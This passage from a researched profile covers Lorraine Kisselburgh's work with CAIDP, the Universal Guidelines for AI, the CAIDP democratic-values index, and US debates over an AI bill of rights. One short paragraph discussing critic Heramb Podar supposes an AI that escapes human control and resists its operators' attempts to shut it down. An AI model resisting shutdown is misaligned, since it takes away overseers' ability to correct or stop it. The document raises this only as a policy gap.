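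Kisselburgh and Rotenberg wrote that "leading scientific and computing societies" had endorsed the guidelines. The science association fits that description, but CAIDP's list of organizations includes neither ACM nor IEEE, the large engineering society. People from both signed as individuals.

### Did they influence later rules?

CAIDP says many of the principles "have been adopted in national law and international AI policy frameworks". The same ideas appear in later documents, but it is much harder to show that anyone took them from the guidelines.

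Bloomberg Law's *Data Protection Authorities Endorse Fairness, Transparency in AI* (2018) reported that data protection officials meeting in Brussels issued their own declaration on the day the Universal Guidelines were launched, calling on developers to reveal algorithms, reduce bias and respect personal data. The two texts overlap, yet neither group could have worked from the other's published version. By 2018 these ideas were common among people who worked on privacy, which is a reason for caution in crediting them to either group.

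The same problem affects EPIC's statement that the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines "reflect several principles" of the Universal Guidelines, because transparency, fairness and accountability were already familiar. When EPIC (2019) reviewed a Council of Europe draft on AI and human rights that August, it found nearly all of its principles there, but had to ask for the missing bans on secret profiling and unitary scores and the missing duty to terminate. These were among the more distinctive parts of the Universal Guidelines, so their presence in another document would be the best evidence of borrowing.

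EPIC's request to the National Science Foundation had little visible effect. The government's updated research plan of June 2019 kept most of the 2016 version and added a strategy on public-private partnerships, according to the National Security Commission on AI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020).

The guidelines are more likely to have influenced the OECD. CSISAC said before the launch that it would propose them as a reference for OECD policy. Rotenberg served on the OECD's group of AI experts, and Wonki Min, who had chaired the group, was scheduled to speak about the guidelines' influence at the 2023 event. The guidelines could therefore have shaped the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but establishing that they did would take an OECD draft or minute that cites them. In May 2019, EPIC (2019) urged NIST to "go further" than the OECD principles by adopting the guidelines too, so the OECD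 had not adopted all of them.

Social scoring is the other plausible case of the guidelines' influence. By 2021, both the EU's proposed AI Act and UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics included bans on it. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg said they were "especially pleased" but did not claim that either body had copied the guidelines. China's scoring system, which they cited, could have prompted all three bans independently. The firmly documented uses of the guidelines are by advocates, mainly EPIC and CSISAC, which based recommendations to governments on them.

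### Criticism at the fifth anniversary

For the 2023 event, CAIDP held a competition for papers of up to 2,000 words and asked entrants, among other things, what the guidelines had missed. Rotenberg and Hickok were among the judges. Niharika Gujela and Jens Meijen won the $1,000 first prize with a paper proposing a "public good obligation" to cover environmental and informational risks. Brian Zhou and Arik Karim, who tied for third, wanted the guidelines updated for generative AI. CAIDP named sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since 2018, although the comments Kisselburgh signed in 2018 had already applied the fairness obligation to women's hiring and pay.

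Heramb Podar, who also tied for third, argued that the guidelines have a "blind spot" about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. The termination duty partly addresses this risk, since many such fears centre on a system that escapes human control. The assessment obligation also helps, because it can stop a dangerous project before it starts.

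Podar still has a good case. A duty to shut down a system once control is impossible works only if somebody can still shut it down, and an AI that resisted its operators might prevent that. The earlier trigger in the 9 October draft would have dealt with this better. The public safety obligation also covers only systems that operate physical devices, so it would not apply to a chatbot that helped someone design a biological weapon. The cybersecurity obligation covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks by them. Neither Kisselburgh nor Rotenberg seems to have published a reply to Podar.

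Abhishek Gupta, a finalist, wrote about the gap between intention and action in the guidelines. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had largely conceded this point two years earlier, when they wrote that the many recommendations on AI ethics had "done little to curb unfair business practices or government surveillance ambitions". They proposed turning principles into law, which the guidelines had called for from the start. Until a legislature does so, the woman the hiring tool rejected can't enforce the guidelines against the company.

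## What does she do at CAIDP, and what has she argued about AI law?

Kisselburgh sits on the board of CAIDP, the policy non-profit that Marc Rotenberg founded after he left EPIC. CAIDP named her chair in October 2023. Her fullest known argument about AI law is an article she and Rotenberg published in November 2021, when the White House was planning an AI bill of rights. The White House released a non-binding version eleven months later, and the federal government has since turned towards deregulation.

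### How CAIDP started

CAIDP began as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston organization founded by a former governor of Massachusetts. Nguyen Tuan, the institute's director, brought Rotenberg there in the summer of 2020, and the two launched CAIDP together. In the preface to CAIDP's first big report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg wrote that leaving EPIC "was not in the plan" and that everyone on the project was a volunteer. CAIDP later incorporated in Washington as an independent non-profit and has had charitable tax status since 20 December 2021.

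Rotenberg is now executive director, and the president is Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics who has also lectured on data ethics at the University of Michigan. They took these titles in 2023. Fortune (2023) still called Rotenberg president at the end of that March, when CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4. By July both held their current titles, according to Carnegie Council's interview with them, *Ways to Influence AI Policy and Governance* (2023). In June 2026 CAIDP also listed Hickok as policy director, and both of them as members of the board that oversees the staff they lead.

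### Kisselburgh's posts

Kisselburgh worked with CAIDP from its first months. CAIDP credited her as one of 23 people on the research team for the 2020 report. The team met every week to review draft country reports and spent several sessions on the scoring method. CAIDP did not say who covered which country.

On 4 May 2021 she hosted an hour-long conversation with Cade Metz, who reports on AI for the New York Times, about *Genius Makers*, his book on the people who brought AI to Google and Facebook. She also joined the History of AI Board of the AI World Society (AIWS), an initiative that Nguyen Tuan established, probably between mid-2020 and the end of her term as head of ACM's policy council in 2021. AIWS did not date its announcement, but it mentioned ACM's 2020 facial recognition principles and described her as the council's current head.

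It is unclear when she joined CAIDP's board, but it was probably after November 2021. The author note on her article from that month identifies Rotenberg as CAIDP's founder but doesn't mention a CAIDP post for her. Her biography in CAIDP's *A Conversation with book author and NYT Reporter Cade Metz* also lists none, though it gives her posts at ACM, EPIC and Purdue.

CAIDP's *AI Policy Events* lists Hickok as chair in 2022. In October 2023, CAIDP put the title "CAIDP Chair" above Kisselburgh's biography for the anniversary of the Universal Guidelines. The biography was out of date and still said she ran the ACM council. But the title was newly added, so it is decent evidence that she was chair. She may have taken over when Hickok became president. By June 2026, Almudena Arpón de Mendívil was chair, and Kisselburgh was a board member with no office or staff post.

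### How the index scores a country

The report Kisselburgh worked on in 2020 became CAIDP's main publication, the AI and Democratic Values Index. Researchers assess each country on 12 metrics, using laws, official actions and other public documents. CAIDP adds up the scores, ranks the countries and sorts them into five tiers.

A government earns credit for endorsing the OECD's AI principles and further credit for carrying them out, and the same goes for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A government that has endorsed the declaration but uses AI for mass surveillance would earn credit for the endorsement but lose it on implementation. Hickok told the Carnegie Council that this gap between commitment and practice is one of the biggest differences between the top tier and the rest. Other metrics cover public participation, access to policy documents, independent oversight and people's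 right to an explanation of automated decisions.

| Edition | Countries | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 23 on the research team |
| 2021 | 50 | More than 100 |
| 2022 | 75 | More than 200 |
| 2023 | 80 | More than 500 |
| 2025 | 80 | More than 1,000 |
| 2026 | 90 | 1,483 |

The first four country figures are listed by the year each edition covered. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) explains that there is no 2024 edition because CAIDP switched to the year of publication in 2025. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP Publishes “Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values”* reported that Germany ranked highest in the first index. The 2026 top tier consists of Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Rotenberg's *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026), a presentation at a Canadian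 business school.

Because the researchers rely on public documents, a government that dislikes its score can check the evidence. The choice of metrics is more open to dispute. CAIDP campaigns for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding international agreement on AI, and also gives countries credit for endorsing it. A government that stayed out for a considered reason would lose marks for disagreeing with CAIDP. A high rank also doesn't show that a country has a general AI law. Yoder and Randolph (2025) acknowledged in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* that Canada's main AI bill failed to pass Parliament, yet Canada led the rankings that year and stayed in the top tier in 2026. Rotenberg reasonably attributes this to Canada's strong privacy law and its rules for automated decisions in government.

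Wendell Wallach, who had been on the 2020 research team, interviewed Rotenberg and Hickok for the Carnegie Council and asked whether a scale of "democratic values" could be fair to countries that are not democracies. Rotenberg replied that CAIDP can credit an undemocratic government for protecting a right and can criticize the United States for setting up an AI commission that met in secret.

### The 2021 article

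In October 2021 Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, two of President Biden's science advisers, called for an AI bill of rights in the magazine Wired. They compared AI with medicines, cars and children's toys, which nobody may sell if they harm many people. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg replied in the Washington Spectator on 2 November. They agreed with the idea, said it closely resembled the Universal Guidelines, and complained that the United States had "mostly stood on the sidelines" while other countries worked on AI legislation.

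They made four recommendations:

1. Choose "a small number of clear, powerful principles" and avoid unnecessary qualifiers, loopholes and exceptions.
2. Build on earlier work, starting with the Universal Guidelines and recent international frameworks.
3. Proceed with both parties. They thought fairness, accountability and transparency could appeal to each, and pointed to the AI caucus in Congress as a foundation.
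4. Move quickly.

The fourth point rested on Kisselburgh and Rotenberg's view that ethics is only a starting point for AI policy. Kisselburgh took ethics seriously, having spent years teaching engineers to reason about it and helped revise a professional code. But an employer can publish ethical principles and still use a biased hiring tool. She and Rotenberg wanted fairer and more transparent hiring and performance decisions, and independent scrutiny of the algorithms that courts use in sentencing.

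They also described two possible futures for AI, one that favours freedom, pluralism and privacy and another that leads to centralization and control. They expected the second unless rules were carefully crafted, because "data naturally favors centralization and control".

They offered no evidence for this in the article, but there is a good case for it. Combining databases often makes them more revealing, as in ACM's case study on linked medical data, so whoever holds one has a reason to want the others. Companies with more users also collect more data, which can help them improve their products and attract still more users. A government that has built a system for tracking faces in public will find it easier to add new uses than to dismantle the system.

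But data is easy to copy, so two companies can use the same dataset at once, which isn't true of oil or land. Developers have also released capable models that anyone can download and run, and engineers can train a model on data that stays on people's own phones. The high cost of computing power may do more than data to concentrate AI in a few companies. "Naturally" is therefore too strong. Their claim is more plausible as a description of incentives, and they seem to have meant it that way, since they thought political will and cooperation between countries could still produce the better outcome.

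### The White House Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. It has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should control their data, know when one of these systems is in use and why it reached its result, and be able to turn to a human instead.

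The Blueprint followed the first recommendation well on brevity but poorly on qualifiers. It had five principles, compared with the Universal Guidelines' twelve, and the drafters addressed the reader directly in plain English. But they promised a human alternative only "where appropriate", and they stated that the document was not binding and was not US government policy. They also left room for exceptions in law enforcement and national security, where Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had been especially worried about surveillance. The Blueprint did not ban secret profiling or general-purpose scoring by governments.

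The Blueprint's drafters built on earlier work, citing the OECD principles and long-standing American rules on fair handling of personal information. All five of their principles closely resemble ones in the Universal Guidelines. Even so, some early critics wanted firmer links to existing frameworks and thought the Blueprint would make more sense as an interpretation of rights Americans already had.

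The White House did not follow the advice on bipartisanship in any lasting way, although the first Trump administration had provided a basis for it by signing the OECD principles in 2019 and issuing an order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies in 2020. The Blueprint came from one president's office and Congress never voted on it, so the next president could abandon it without Congress's approval.

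A year is quick for a government document of this size. But Kisselburgh and Rotenberg had asked for "concrete outcomes", and the Blueprint was another set of recommendations. Like the Universal Guidelines, it gave a rejected job applicant no enforceable rights. CAIDP (2023) still put the Blueprint first in its list of the top AI policy moments of 2022.

### What happened to the Blueprint

For a while the government moved towards firmer rules. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test for discrimination in AI systems that affect people's rights, notify the people affected and offer human review. These instructions were the closest the Blueprint's principles came to being binding across the government, but they did not cover private employers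 or banks.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists in its timeline of major policy news. That April the budget office replaced its instructions to agencies but kept testing before deployment and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, so some of the substance survived inside government after the White House had dropped the idea of a bill of rights.

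The states have become the main source of new AI law. Before the 2025 legislative sessions, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an open letter listing 30 states with laws on deepfakes but only California, Minnesota and Utah with laws on AI transparency. Most states had dealt with fake images and recordings before the opaque decisions that concerned Kisselburgh and Rotenberg.

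In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The dispute was still going in the summer of 2026, when Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation commented on an FTC draft in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

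CAIDP put the United States in the third of its five tiers in 2026. Rotenberg called this a significant downgrade and blamed the administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its pursuit of "AI dominance". Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that state laws may be holding up the country's position. Together, these explanations imply that the rating could fall further if the federal government overrides those laws.

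### The case against new rules

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, attacked the Blueprint soon after it appeared. He argued that Americans don't need special rules to protect their civil liberties from algorithms, because the laws against discrimination (such as refusing to hire women) and unlawful surveillance already apply whether or not a computer is involved.

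The administration's argument against state laws is more practical. If every state writes its own rules, a company may have to comply with 50 different sets, which a large developer can afford but a start-up may not. Supporters of deregulation add that delay would help China. The point about start-ups is a problem for Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, because rules that only the largest companies can afford would encourage the centralization they feared. It also supports having one clear federal law, which is roughly what they had asked for.

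Castro is right that existing law already covers much of what AI does. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's ordinary consumer protection law, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. EPIC concluded that "No law has an AI exemption", which is close to Castro's premise, though EPIC has campaigned for new AI rules for years. They disagree about whether people can use the existing laws. A woman who hears an interviewer say he won't hire women knows that she has a claim. If software screens her out, she may never learn that it was involved, let alone that it scored women lower. A right to notice and an explanation would give her evidence she needs for a discrimination claim and might not otherwise find. This is a better argument for an AI bill of rights than any claim that AI operates outside the law.

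CAIDP has sided with the states over AI law. In May 2025 it urged the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law or policy that overrides state ones. CAIDP says that in July 2026 it joined other AI experts in filing a court brief that supports California's law on disclosing training data. It is unknown whether Kisselburgh signed or helped write either document. Her 2021 article with Rotenberg doesn't settle what she thinks about pre-emption, because it discusses only national and international policy.
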